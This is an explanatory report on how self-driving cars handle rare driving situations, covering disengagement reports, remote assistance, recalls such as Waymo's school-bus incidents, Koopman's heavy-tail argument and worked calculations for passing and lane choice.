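# Rare driving situations, self-driving car failures and what disengagement reports show

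## What is a disengagement, and what is the long tail of driving situations?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer drives, on certain roads and in certain conditions, while nobody on board steers or keeps watch. The equipment that does this is an automated driving system (ADS). *Order to Adopt*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination.

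Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. By August 2026 its cars had covered 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Self-driving cars handle most miles well, but they also fail in situations that a human driver would hardly notice as difficult, such as when they are behind a double-parked van, choosing a lane at a junction, or facing a few cones and a police officer's raised hand. For more than ten years, the best-known public record of such trouble was California's count of disengagements, the moments when the person in a test car took over from the computer.

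### From the sensors to the steering wheel

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a marked crossing and a woman is waiting at the kerb. The car first has to detect her with its sensors. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects; Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo's software matches the lidar measurements to pixels in the camera images. This step, called sensor fusion, gives the software both the woman's exact position and her appearance. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them missing.

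The software next has to recognize objects, identifying one cluster of pixels and laser returns as a person and another as a fire hydrant. In early systems, a programmer decided which facts to store about each object, such as its type and speed. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that a hand-made list keeps details of little use and can drop ones that matter. Waymo's system now learns in training how to represent each object as a string of numbers. The newsletter infers from an earlier Waymo research paper that the numbers for a pedestrian may capture the position of her head, arms and legs.

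The software then has to predict what she will do, which is harder. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo says its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, along with the speed and closeness of other vehicles. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested this in San Francisco by taking one step into a marked crossing and then pausing. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not yield. Fowler argued that California law requires a car to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, regardless of what they seem to intend. One man's test can't establish a failure rate, but the results fit Waymo's own account, which implies that a car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on.

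The system uses the predictions to plan a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. The car might stop at the line or carry on. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer of onboard software that checks each trajectory. The last step, control, turns the trajectory into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a car that has started to carry on can still brake if the woman steps forward.

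In a modular system, each of these steps is handled by separate software whose output engineers can read. Early Waymo cars had one model for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. Such systems also commonly use a high-definition map, a stored survey of lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings, which gives the location of the crossing before the sensors detect it. If the car fails to yield, engineers can look for the step that failed. The software may never have listed the woman as an object, or it may have listed her but given her a low probability of crossing.

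An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it as a direct mapping from raw sensor data to driving actions. The network learns from recorded driving and need not contain anything that corresponds to "pedestrian, probably waiting". Xu and colleagues, who work at Waymo, say modular designs are easier to interpret and debug, while end-to-end designs scale better because people no longer have to label the intermediate steps. Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi have taken the end-to-end route. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that writing human values into code proved very difficult.

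In practice the two camps overlap. Waymo's current system has three large parts: a fast one that fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and produces trajectories. Waymo trains them together, passing error signals back from the decoder to the other two, so in that sense its system is also end-to-end. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert" beside the main network. Understanding AI concludes that the differences are smaller than either side wants to admit. Thirumalai still maintained in August 2026 that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record, and left the question open.

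### Where the human sits

Supervised driver assistance steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is the familiar example. FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", but the product requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes such systems as Level 2 and uses the term ADS only for Level 3 and above. At the crossing, the car's owner intervenes by pressing the brake.

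A test driver sits in the driver's seat and monitors an automated driving system (ADS) that its developer hopes will one day drive alone. The test driver must be able to take over immediately. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020), a student project at the chip maker Nvidia, describes a form that appears on a screen in the car after a takeover there. The crew enters the reason, the car's position and how rough the moment felt. The car will not return to automated mode until they submit the form.

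In a driverless service, nobody on board is responsible for taking over. Instead, the car can get remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre gives it information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. The California DMV rules distinguish this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck that gets no answer to a request will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In a letter to the same senator, Waymo states that its agents typically answer within seconds, that the ADS may reject their advice, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives.

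Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to watch each car continuously, though not every car is on the road at once. Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

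This procedure failed in a case in Austin, Texas, described in a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped by itself for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, although it had the authority to reject the agent's answer.

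Remote assistance can also fail when too many requests arrive at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, treating them as four-way stops, but some also sent requests for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests piled up and that the delays added to congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) relays local reports of cars blocking intersections. Remote agents also have duties after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

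### Disengagements and recalls

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes it as the test driver taking control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The state collected annual reports of disengagements until it changed its rules in 2026.

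Either the system or the driver can start a disengagement. In a system-initiated disengagement, the software detects a fault, such as a dead camera or a position that no longer matches the map, and signals the test driver to take the wheel. The system can only flag faults it can detect. In a driver-initiated disengagement, the test driver decides to take over, for example by braking when she sees a pedestrian lean forward and thinks the car is going too fast. The car might have yielded half a second later, but nobody on board can know. Because these takeovers depend on the driver's judgement, a cautious driver will produce more disengagements than a bold one with identical software. Some switches to manual driving do not indicate a problem. For example, the causes on Nvidia's form included the end of the drive.

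California's disengagement reports left out supervised driver assistance and commercial service under a deployment permit. A request for remote assistance doesn't count as a disengagement either, because the automated driving system stays in charge throughout. The San Francisco power cut therefore stranded self-driving cars without adding any reportable disengagements.

Recalls show the public some of the failures in a fleet already in service. A software recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that a safety defect exists. A company that owns all its cars can install new software itself, or restrict where and when the cars drive, before it files the notice. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school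 bus passing* (2025) reported a recall in early December, and Waymo notified NHTSA on 10 December. The notice covered 3,067 vehicles, roughly the whole fleet, yet service continued, and Waymo declined the Austin school district's request to suspend it. The failure in Austin on 12 January came a month after the notice. A recall establishes that a company has declared a defect and offered a remedy, but not that the remedy works.

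### The long tail

Developers limit the problem by giving each ADS an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and times they designed it to handle. One company may exclude freeways, and another may exclude snow. If the car reaches the edge of its domain or a part fails, the ADS is supposed to bring the car to a stable stop, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. But if the domain includes city streets, developers cannot exclude all the unexpected things that happen there, such as a delivery van stopping in the only lane.

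The long tail is the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks situations by frequency. A few, such as following a lane or waiting at a red light, form a high peak at one end, and the rest form a long, low tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a work on driving simulation, applies the term within a fixed operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the car is meant to handle, so the tail remains even after the developer has excluded all other conditions.

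Xu and colleagues measured how rare long-tail situations are. They ran automatic search rules over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, and 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, matched. Human reviewers then kept around 30 per cent of those miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The figure depends on the search rules Waymo chose. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would drive about three such miles a year, while Waymo's fleet, which covers four million miles a week, would drive about 1,200 a week.

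Researchers disagree about which situations belong in the long tail. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset in which overtaking, lane changes and night driving count as long-tail driving because they are uncommon in the recordings, which mostly show cars going straight or making regular turns. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts an unusual element only if it makes the car brake, wait, swerve or otherwise clearly change its behaviour, so an uneventful lane change would be routine. On its ten-point scale, a strange sight that requires no response from the car scores three or four, and only imminent collisions and highly atypical hazards score nine or ten.

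Rarity in the logs is also a poor guide to how strange a situation would seem to a person. Waymo gives a burning vehicle on the road ahead as an example of an extremely rare event, and most human drivers would hesitate there too. Passing a stopped van takes up a tiny share of all miles, but any experienced driver has done it many times. Xu and colleagues' collection includes both kinds of situation. It has a flock of birds and a falling scooter, but also whole categories for construction zones, cyclists, lane changes and vehicles that cut in. Junctions, debris and pedestrians make up the largest shares.

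Test cars have had trouble from early on with situations that are rare per mile but ordinary to people. The car-parts maker Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, about one every 18 miles, according to a summary of one of its early filings by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed allowing the cars on the road without drivers. The reasons Delphi gave included construction zones, poor lane markings, pedestrians, cyclists and lane changes in heavy traffic.

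## Why do rare situations keep appearing after millions of miles?

When test drivers have to take over as often as Delphi's did, almost any software fix makes a visible difference. Later fixes may help much less, depending on how many different kinds of problem cause the failures. A failure rate doesn't show how many there are.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose two fleets each meet a problem once every 10,000 miles. Fleet A has 10 kinds of problem, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. Fleet B has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A regulator who saw only the overall failure rates could not tell the fleets apart.

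Each fleet now drives a million miles and encounters about 100 problems. Fleet A encounters each of its 10 kinds about 10 times. If problems arrive independently, the chance of missing a given kind is about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers have almost certainly seen all ten. Once they repair those, the failures stop. Fleet B's 100 problems are nearly all of different kinds, so after its engineers repair them, about 9,900 of the 10,000 kinds remain. The fleet then encounters a problem about every 10,100 miles instead of every 10,000, an improvement of about 1 per cent.

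More driving helps fleet B, but slowly. Even if engineers perfectly fix each kind of rare situation the first time it appears, the fleet must drive about 69 million miles to halve its failure rate, and about 1.2 billion miles before they can be 95 per cent sure it has met all 10,000 kinds.

Real fleets presumably have a mixture of common and rare problems. A fleet C with fleet A's ten kinds of problem and all of fleet B's would meet a problem every 5,000 miles. Repairs after the first million miles would remove the ten common kinds and halve the failure rate, but repairs after the second million would cut the remaining rate by only about 1 per cent. A developer who extrapolated from the first million miles would greatly underestimate how long it would take to finish.

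### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

The two fleets illustrate an argument by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a developer that had tested its cars for a billion miles and met an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer would have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed every bug. If there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it would have seen 1 per cent of them, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

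Koopman's "heavy tail" is another name for the long tail. He criticized the practice of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. In a post titled *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that this process alone might never make the cars acceptably safe. They would also have to handle novel situations well and detect when they had met something unexpected.

Koopman chose his numbers for illustration and did not measure them, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. He also assumed that the surprises are equally frequent and that every repair works. The second assumption favours the developer. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers may struggle to diagnose the cause of a failure correctly when the repair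 is to retrain a neural network.

The most questionable assumption is that each kind of problem needs its own repair, because a learned system does not store one rule per situation. When engineers train a network on recordings of a road worker holding a stop sign, they also change its response to other workers and other signs. If this generalisation is broad, fleet B has far fewer separate problems than it seems to have. If each repair also fixes nine related kinds of problem, repairs after the first million miles cut the failure rate by nearly 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If each repair fixes 100 kinds, the cut is about 63 per cent, and at 1,000 kinds per repair fleet B behaves like fleet A.

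So the dispute is about how much one repair covers, which has to be tested by experiment. Koopman grants in his post that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation "will help". In his talk, he gave reasons to doubt that a network groups similar cases the way a person would. One perception system missed a pedestrian standing next to a light pole and a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle. Those examples are from 2018, so they can't show how well the much larger networks of 2026 generalise.

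In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails even on the problem it targets. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but calls this speculation. Although this is only one case, it casts some doubt on the expectation that one fix will solve a hundred related problems.

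### Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

The engineers in the example cannot see how many kinds of problem exist. They have only a log of the problems so far. A statistical rule called the Good-Turing estimate lets them judge from that log how much they are missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime code-breaking. The rule is that the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events:

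chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (all events)

The share of logged events whose kind appears only once estimates how often a fleet with about this much experience meets something new. This works because we can treat each event in the log as if the fleet met it after all the others. The event would then be new exactly when no other event in the log is of the same kind.

The chance that a fleet's next problem will be of a new kind can be estimated from the share of problems in its log that are one-offs, the only ones of their kind. After a million miles, fleet A's log has 100 problems, and each kind appears about ten times. There are no one-offs, so the estimate is 0, while the true chance is about 1 in 22,000. Fleet B's log also has 100 problems, but about 99 are one-offs, so the estimate is 99 per cent, which matches the true figure. Fleet C's log has about 200 problems,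 including 99 one-offs, so the estimate is about 50 per cent.

These percentages are also the share of the old failure rate that would remain if engineers fixed every kind of failure they had seen and each fix worked only on its own kind. Almost none would remain for fleet A, half for fleet C, and 99 per cent for fleet B. A developer could therefore use the estimate to decide whether more rounds of driving and fixing are worthwhile.

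To apply the estimate to real cars, engineers need a log from a single version of the software, because repairs made along the way prevent repeats and make every event look new. They also have to decide which events are of the same kind. They will find few one-offs if they file every blocked lane under "construction", and a great many if they separate cones on the left from cones on the right and wet roads from dry ones. The most useful test is probably whether the same repair would fix both events, but engineers can only guess at that beforehand. The estimate also doesn't distinguish a new kind of problem that delays a passenger from one that kills somebody.

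### How ordinary elements make rare situations

Some rare situations contain a strange object. At naval air stations, for example, Koopman has seen a stop sign that tells drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Many other rare situations contain only things that a car has encountered thousands of times.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a cone in one mile out of 50, a merge in one out of 10, a police car in one out of 200 and rain in one out of 20. If these were independent, all four would occur together in one mile out of 2 million. Adding a fifth element found in one mile out of 100, such as a broken traffic light, would make it one mile out of 200 million. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so its whole fleet might have met that situation once.

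In real driving, these elements are not independent. Crashes bring police cars and cones, and rain makes crashes more likely, so this combination is surely more common than the figure we get by multiplying the separate frequencies. Other combinations are rarer than that method would predict. Either way, each added condition reduces the share of miles that match.

A rare combination is only a problem if the parts change each other's meaning. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the car also has to work out how they fit together, perhaps from a bright vest or from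 whether the pole is standing in the road.

Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish corner cases from edge cases. A corner case is an unusual combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. It becomes an edge case only if the combination has some new effect that the system can't handle without special design work. Most corner cases are therefore harmless to a good system. A car that has learned how ice and low sun each affect driving may generalise and cope with both at once, even though nobody trained it on the combination.

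### Why nobody can complete the list

Testing every situation in the car's operational design domain one by one is hard because the number of situations grows so quickly with the number of features used to describe them. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes each scenario by which features are present or absent, such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so three features give eight classes and 30 give more than a billion. The method uses tree structures to remove impossible combinations, such as overtaking where there is only one lane. A developer can then count the remaining classes that are missing from its recorded drives.

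The same growth happens inside the software. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical self-driving car with 100 subsystems. Its engineers have already fixed the easy faults, so the remaining failures come from interactions among about six subsystems at a time. There are roughly 1.2 billion ways to choose six subsystems out of 100. Most of those groups would never cause trouble, but nobody could test them all to find the ones that do.

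A list of hazards can only combine features that somebody thought to include. This is a greater difficulty than the list's length, which a fast enough computer could in principle handle. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. A tester listing hazards would have written "pedestrian" and had no reason to add the colour of the coat. According to Koopman, Kane and Black, a light haze that a person would barely notice can also make perception fail.

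For this reason Koopman now defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the street. This definition explains why a car that has driven millions of miles can still fail to handle a double-parked van. It also leads him to say that every mistake a car makes, except those caused by equipment defects, is an edge case by definition. In that sense, the claim that edge cases will never go away means little more than that cars will keep making mistakes, and it does not support the idea of a heavy tail.

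Rare situations also differ from place to place and from day to day. Koopman mentions the chairs residents use to reserve parking spaces, crowds walking to worship on Friday evenings, Halloween, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a local driving habit.

### Measuring the tail in driving data

One could test the heavy-tail argument directly by counting the distinct kinds of situation in a fleet's recordings as the miles add up. The fleet resembles A if the count levels off and B if it keeps climbing.

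*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) addresses part of this by adapting the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set. Here the packets are recorded traffic scenarios and the coupons are categories of scenario. The puzzle covers only coupons that the collector already knows about, so the method adds one imaginary category that nobody has seen, gives it a chosen probability, and scales down the probabilities of the known categories to make room. It then calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs to contain every category, including the imaginary one, at a chosen level of confidence.

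A developer needs about 3,000 scenarios to be 95 per cent confident of seeing a single category at least once if it makes up one scenario in 1,000, and about 3 million if it makes up one in a million. A dataset large enough to contain an imaginary category of a given frequency should also contain every more frequent category. The developer can therefore show that its data are complete down to some frequency, but can never show that they include every rarer category. Completeness is easier to reach on highways, which have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians.

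High scores on such tests can mislead, because even a score of 95 per cent may reflect a short list of items. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) separates coverage from completeness. Coverage measures how much of a list of relevant items the collected scenarios include. Completeness is whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operational design domain, and whether the scenarios capture everything relevant in those data. According to the paper, a database can have high coverage even if its scenarios leave out relevant aspects of the data.

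Some evidence suggests that vehicle behaviour has heavy tails. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one statistical model to recordings of human drivers in Germany and the United States and to several collections of automated driving, including Waymo's. The model is a power law, in which extreme values become rarer much more slowly than they do under a bell curve. It fit rare, safety-critical behaviour as well as common patterns, and simulations that used it produced crash rates consistent with real crash statistics. Other vehicles should therefore do extreme things more often than a bell curve would predict. Koopman's question remains open, however, because this result does not establish how many kinds of situation there are. The search by Xu and colleagues does not establish this either, because it measured what share of Waymo's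 miles was rare, not how fast new kinds appeared.

### What a larger fleet meets

A fleet that drives more will meet rare situations more often, however many kinds there are. In late 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. At that pace, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles comes up about every five weeks. By June 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting more than 4 million miles a week, at which the same situation comes up about every two and a half weeks.

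The company's running totals support the newer figure. They rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September, 18 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That is about 2.5 million miles a week, more than NHTSA's figure for the whole fleet less than a year earlier.

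| How often the situation occurs | One person driving 10,000 miles a year | Fleet driving 2 million miles a week | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | Every 100 years | Twice a week | Four times a week |
| Once per 10 million miles | Every 1,000 years | Every 5 weeks | Every 2.5 weeks |
| Once per 100 million miles | Every 10,000 years | About once a year | About twice a year |
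| Once per 100 billion miles | Every 10 million years | About every 960 years | About every 480 years |

Human drivers haven't practised for most of these situations either, so they improvise. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something about the scene felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

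If a fleet doubles its mileage and halves its failures per mile, the number of failures each week stays the same, and people who follow the news may think the cars have not improved. NHTSA also considered mileage in its school-bus investigation, which began with a media report of one Waymo car in Atlanta. The agency concluded that similar earlier incidents were very likely, based on the fleet's mileage and talks with Waymo. The school district in Austin had documented 19 such incidents.

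Requests for help roughly indicate how often the cars' software is uncertain. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California from July to September. That is about 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the quarter before, so the total grew in step with the mileage. The count does not separate new situations from old ones, so the flat rate could come from a fleet like Fleet B or from one that kept requesting help with the same familiar situations.

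A larger fleet also lowers its failure rate sooner. At Waymo's present scale of 4 million miles a week, fleet B would take about four months to cover the 69 million miles it needs to halve its failure rate. With the 100,000 kinds of situation in Koopman's talk, each arriving once per 100 billion miles, the same fleet would need more than 300 years.

Rare situations can also arrive together, which the averages in the table don't show. Koopman, Kane and Black list floods, blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes as events that affect many cars at once, and every car in a fleet may have the same software defect. A situation that averages one appearance every few weeks might be absent for years and then affect hundreds of cars in one evening, before engineers can fix anything. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, many cars encountered dark traffic lights at once.

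## Why do self-driving cars misjudge a pass or choose the wrong lane on ordinary roads?

To pass a slow truck or a stopped van on a road with one lane in each direction, a self-driving car has to spend several seconds in the oncoming lane. Before it pulls out, its software has to predict what other drivers will do in that time. It has to judge whether the vehicle ahead is parked, queuing or about to move, how far ahead it can see, how fast the oncoming traffic is, and whether there will be room to return. A mistake in any one of these judgements can spoil the pass, even with no strange object or rare combination of events involved.

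### How much clear road a pass needs

Suppose a car doing 55 mph comes up behind a truck doing 45 mph on a rural road. To pass, it has to gain about 60 m on the truck: roughly 20 m for the gap behind, 20 m for the truck's length, and 20 m for the car's own length and a gap in front. It gains on the truck at 10 mph, or about 4.5 m per second, so the pass takes about 13 seconds. In that time the car covers about 330 m, and so does an oncoming car at 55 mph. The road therefore has to be clear for at least 660 m when the car pulls out, and that distance includes no safety margin.

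More generally, if the car's speed is v, the truck's is u, the oncoming car's is w, and the car has to gain a distance G, then

clear road needed = G × (v + w) ÷ (v − u)

If the oncoming car is doing 70 mph instead of 55, it covers about 420 m during the pass, which is 90 m more. A pass begun with exactly 660 m clear would then bring the two cars together about 1.6 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete. An error about the truck's speed matters far more, because the passing time is inversely proportional to the small difference between the car's speed and the truck's. If the truck speeds up by 5 mph to 50 mph, that difference halves, the pass takes 27 seconds and the car needs 1,320 m of clear road. The extra 660 m is about seven times the extra distance needed when the oncoming car is 15 mph faster.

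The calculation also assumes that the car is already going 55 mph when it pulls out. If the car has been following at 45 mph and accelerates gently, the pass takes about a second and a half longer.

Speed is hard to measure with a camera at such distances. On a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, an oncoming car 1.8 m wide and 660 m away is about 10 pixels wide. A second later it is about 10.8 pixels wide if it is travelling at 55 mph and about 10.9 if it is travelling at 70, so the software would have to distinguish the two speeds by a tenth of a pixel. Watching for longer helps because the software can combine many frames, but the truck hides part of the road in the meantime. Radar measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning signal, if that signal is strong enough to pick out the oncoming car.

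A car that has misjudged a pass can abandon it only early on. Halfway through, when the car is beside the truck, finishing the pass takes another 6.7 seconds and requires about 330 m between it and the oncoming car. Braking moderately to 35 mph and dropping back behind the truck takes nearly 10 seconds and requires about 400 m. The software therefore has to detect the danger before the halfway point.

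A developer can avoid the problem by forbidding the car to pass moving vehicles on such roads. Staying behind the truck for 10 miles adds less than two and a half minutes to the trip. An equivalent rule in a city would leave the car stuck behind a delivery van that has stopped in the only lane and may stay there for twenty minutes.

Distances in town are shorter. Suppose the self-driving car has to travel 30 m in the opposing lane at 15 mph to get round the van. This takes about 4.5 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 30 mph covers 60 m, so the self-driving car needs about 90 m of clear road.

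| Situation | Duration | Car covers | Oncoming car covers | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at 45 mph, oncoming car at 55 mph | 13 s | 330 m | 330 m | 660 m |
| The same truck, oncoming car at 70 mph | 13 s | 330 m | 420 m | 750 m |
| Truck at 50 mph, oncoming car at 55 mph | 27 s | 660 m | 660 m | 1,320 m |
| One parked van in town | 4.5 s | 30 m | 60 m | 90 m |
| A van at the back of a queue, with five cars in front of it | 10 s | 65 m | 130 m | 195 m |

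Ninety metres can be hard to check because the van that blocks the lane also blocks the view. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the van is 2 m wide, and both vehicles are centred in their lane. From 15 m behind the van, a sensor in the middle of the car's roof can see only about 52 m along the centre of the opposing lane, because the van's rear corner hides the rest. If the car shifts half a metre to the left, which it can do without crossing the line, the view lengthens to about 90 m. If it instead stays centred and pulls up 5 m behind the van, the view shrinks to about 17 m. A sensor on the car's left front corner would see farther, but its view would also depend on where the car waits. The car therefore has to choose a waiting position with a good view before it knows whether it will pass.

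### Parked, queuing or about to move

The van example assumes one vehicle to pass and an empty lane beyond it. If the van is instead the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, with five cars in front of it that each take up about 7 m, the self-driving car would spend nearly 10 seconds in the opposing lane. It would then arrive at the junction with no gap to return to, facing any traffic turning into the street.

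Human drivers tell a double-parked van from one queuing at a light by signs such as hazard lights, an open rear door, an empty driver's seat or a courier carrying a parcel. They also look past the van to see whether the light is red. None of these signs is conclusive. A queuing driver may have broken down and put the hazard lights on, while a driver letting out a passenger may keep a foot on the brake and leave at any moment. The van may also block the view of the traffic light and every vehicle ahead for a driver directly behind it.

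The car can get better evidence by waiting. If the van stays put when the light turns green and other cars move off, it is probably parked. But the car may have to sit through a whole signal cycle to find this out, with traffic building up behind it.

The van's position on the street matters as much as its appearance. Suppose, for illustration, that the software correctly labels 90 per cent of double-parked vehicles but also labels 2 per cent of queuing vehicles as double-parked. In the middle of a block, perhaps 80 of every 100 stationary vehicles in the lane are double-parked. On average, the software labels 72 of those correctly and mislabels 0.4 of the 20 queuing vehicles, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its "double-parked" labels are wrong. Just before a traffic light, perhaps only 5 of every 100 are double-parked. The software then labels an average of 4.5 of those correctly and mislabels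 1.9 of the 95 queuing vehicles. About 30 per cent of its "double-parked" labels are wrong there, even though its error rate for each kind of vehicle is the same in both places.

Engineers can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence near junctions before the car treats a stopped vehicle as parked. The car will then wait longer behind vans that really are parked near a corner, delaying the traffic behind it. Mistaking a queue for a parked van is more dangerous, because the car then drives into the opposing lane for no reason. A cautious developer will accept a good deal of delay to avoid this, though a fleet that often blocks streets will soon annoy the city.

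A self-driving car can also misjudge a pass when a stopped vehicle is about to move. The software may correctly detect that a van is stationary and the lane beyond it is empty, but the van then pulls away while the car is alongside. Once the van reaches 15 mph, the car is no longer faster than the van. It has to speed up, drop back or rely on the van driver to give way while it is still in the opposing lane. Predicting what the van will do in the next few seconds is therefore as important as classifying it correctly now.

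### How a car ends up in the wrong lane

A self-driving car can choose the wrong lane when the painted lines are worn, misleading or missing. Road crews who move a lane often leave a visible scar where they ground off the old line, and on a wet road at night the scar can shine more brightly than the new paint. The car then has to choose between two plausible sets of lines that lead to different lanes. Inside a large junction there may be no lines, so the software has to work out a path from the car's current lane to the correct lane on the far side.

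A stored map can help with all of this, because it contains the lanes even where the paint can't be seen. It fails when the road has changed since the survey. If a city turns a lane that used to go straight on into a left-turn lane, the new arrow on the road will be right and the map will be wrong. At the next junction, the map may be right but the arrow worn away or covered by a queue, so the cameras can't help. A car that always follows the map will therefore make mistakes wherever a crew has repainted the road, and always following the cameras instead will cause mistakes wherever the paint is faint or hidden.

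Whether engineers prefer to trust the map or the sensors, the software also has to recognize when the two conflict and decide how much evidence should override a map that has been right at thousands of earlier junctions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) lists map discrepancies among the leading causes of takeovers by test drivers, based on California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023.

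Turn-only lanes also leave little time. A car at 30 mph that detects an arrow 40 m ahead reaches it in three seconds. A lane change normally takes four or five, and the car may have to wait for a gap first. If it can't leave the lane in time, the lawful choice is to take the turn and find another route, which usually adds a minute or two. Going straight keeps the car on its route but surprises drivers alongside, who expect it to turn. Whether the software makes the lawful choice depends on how heavily it is set to penalize a detour compared with a traffic violation, and engineers can get that balance wrong even if the cameras read the arrow correctly.

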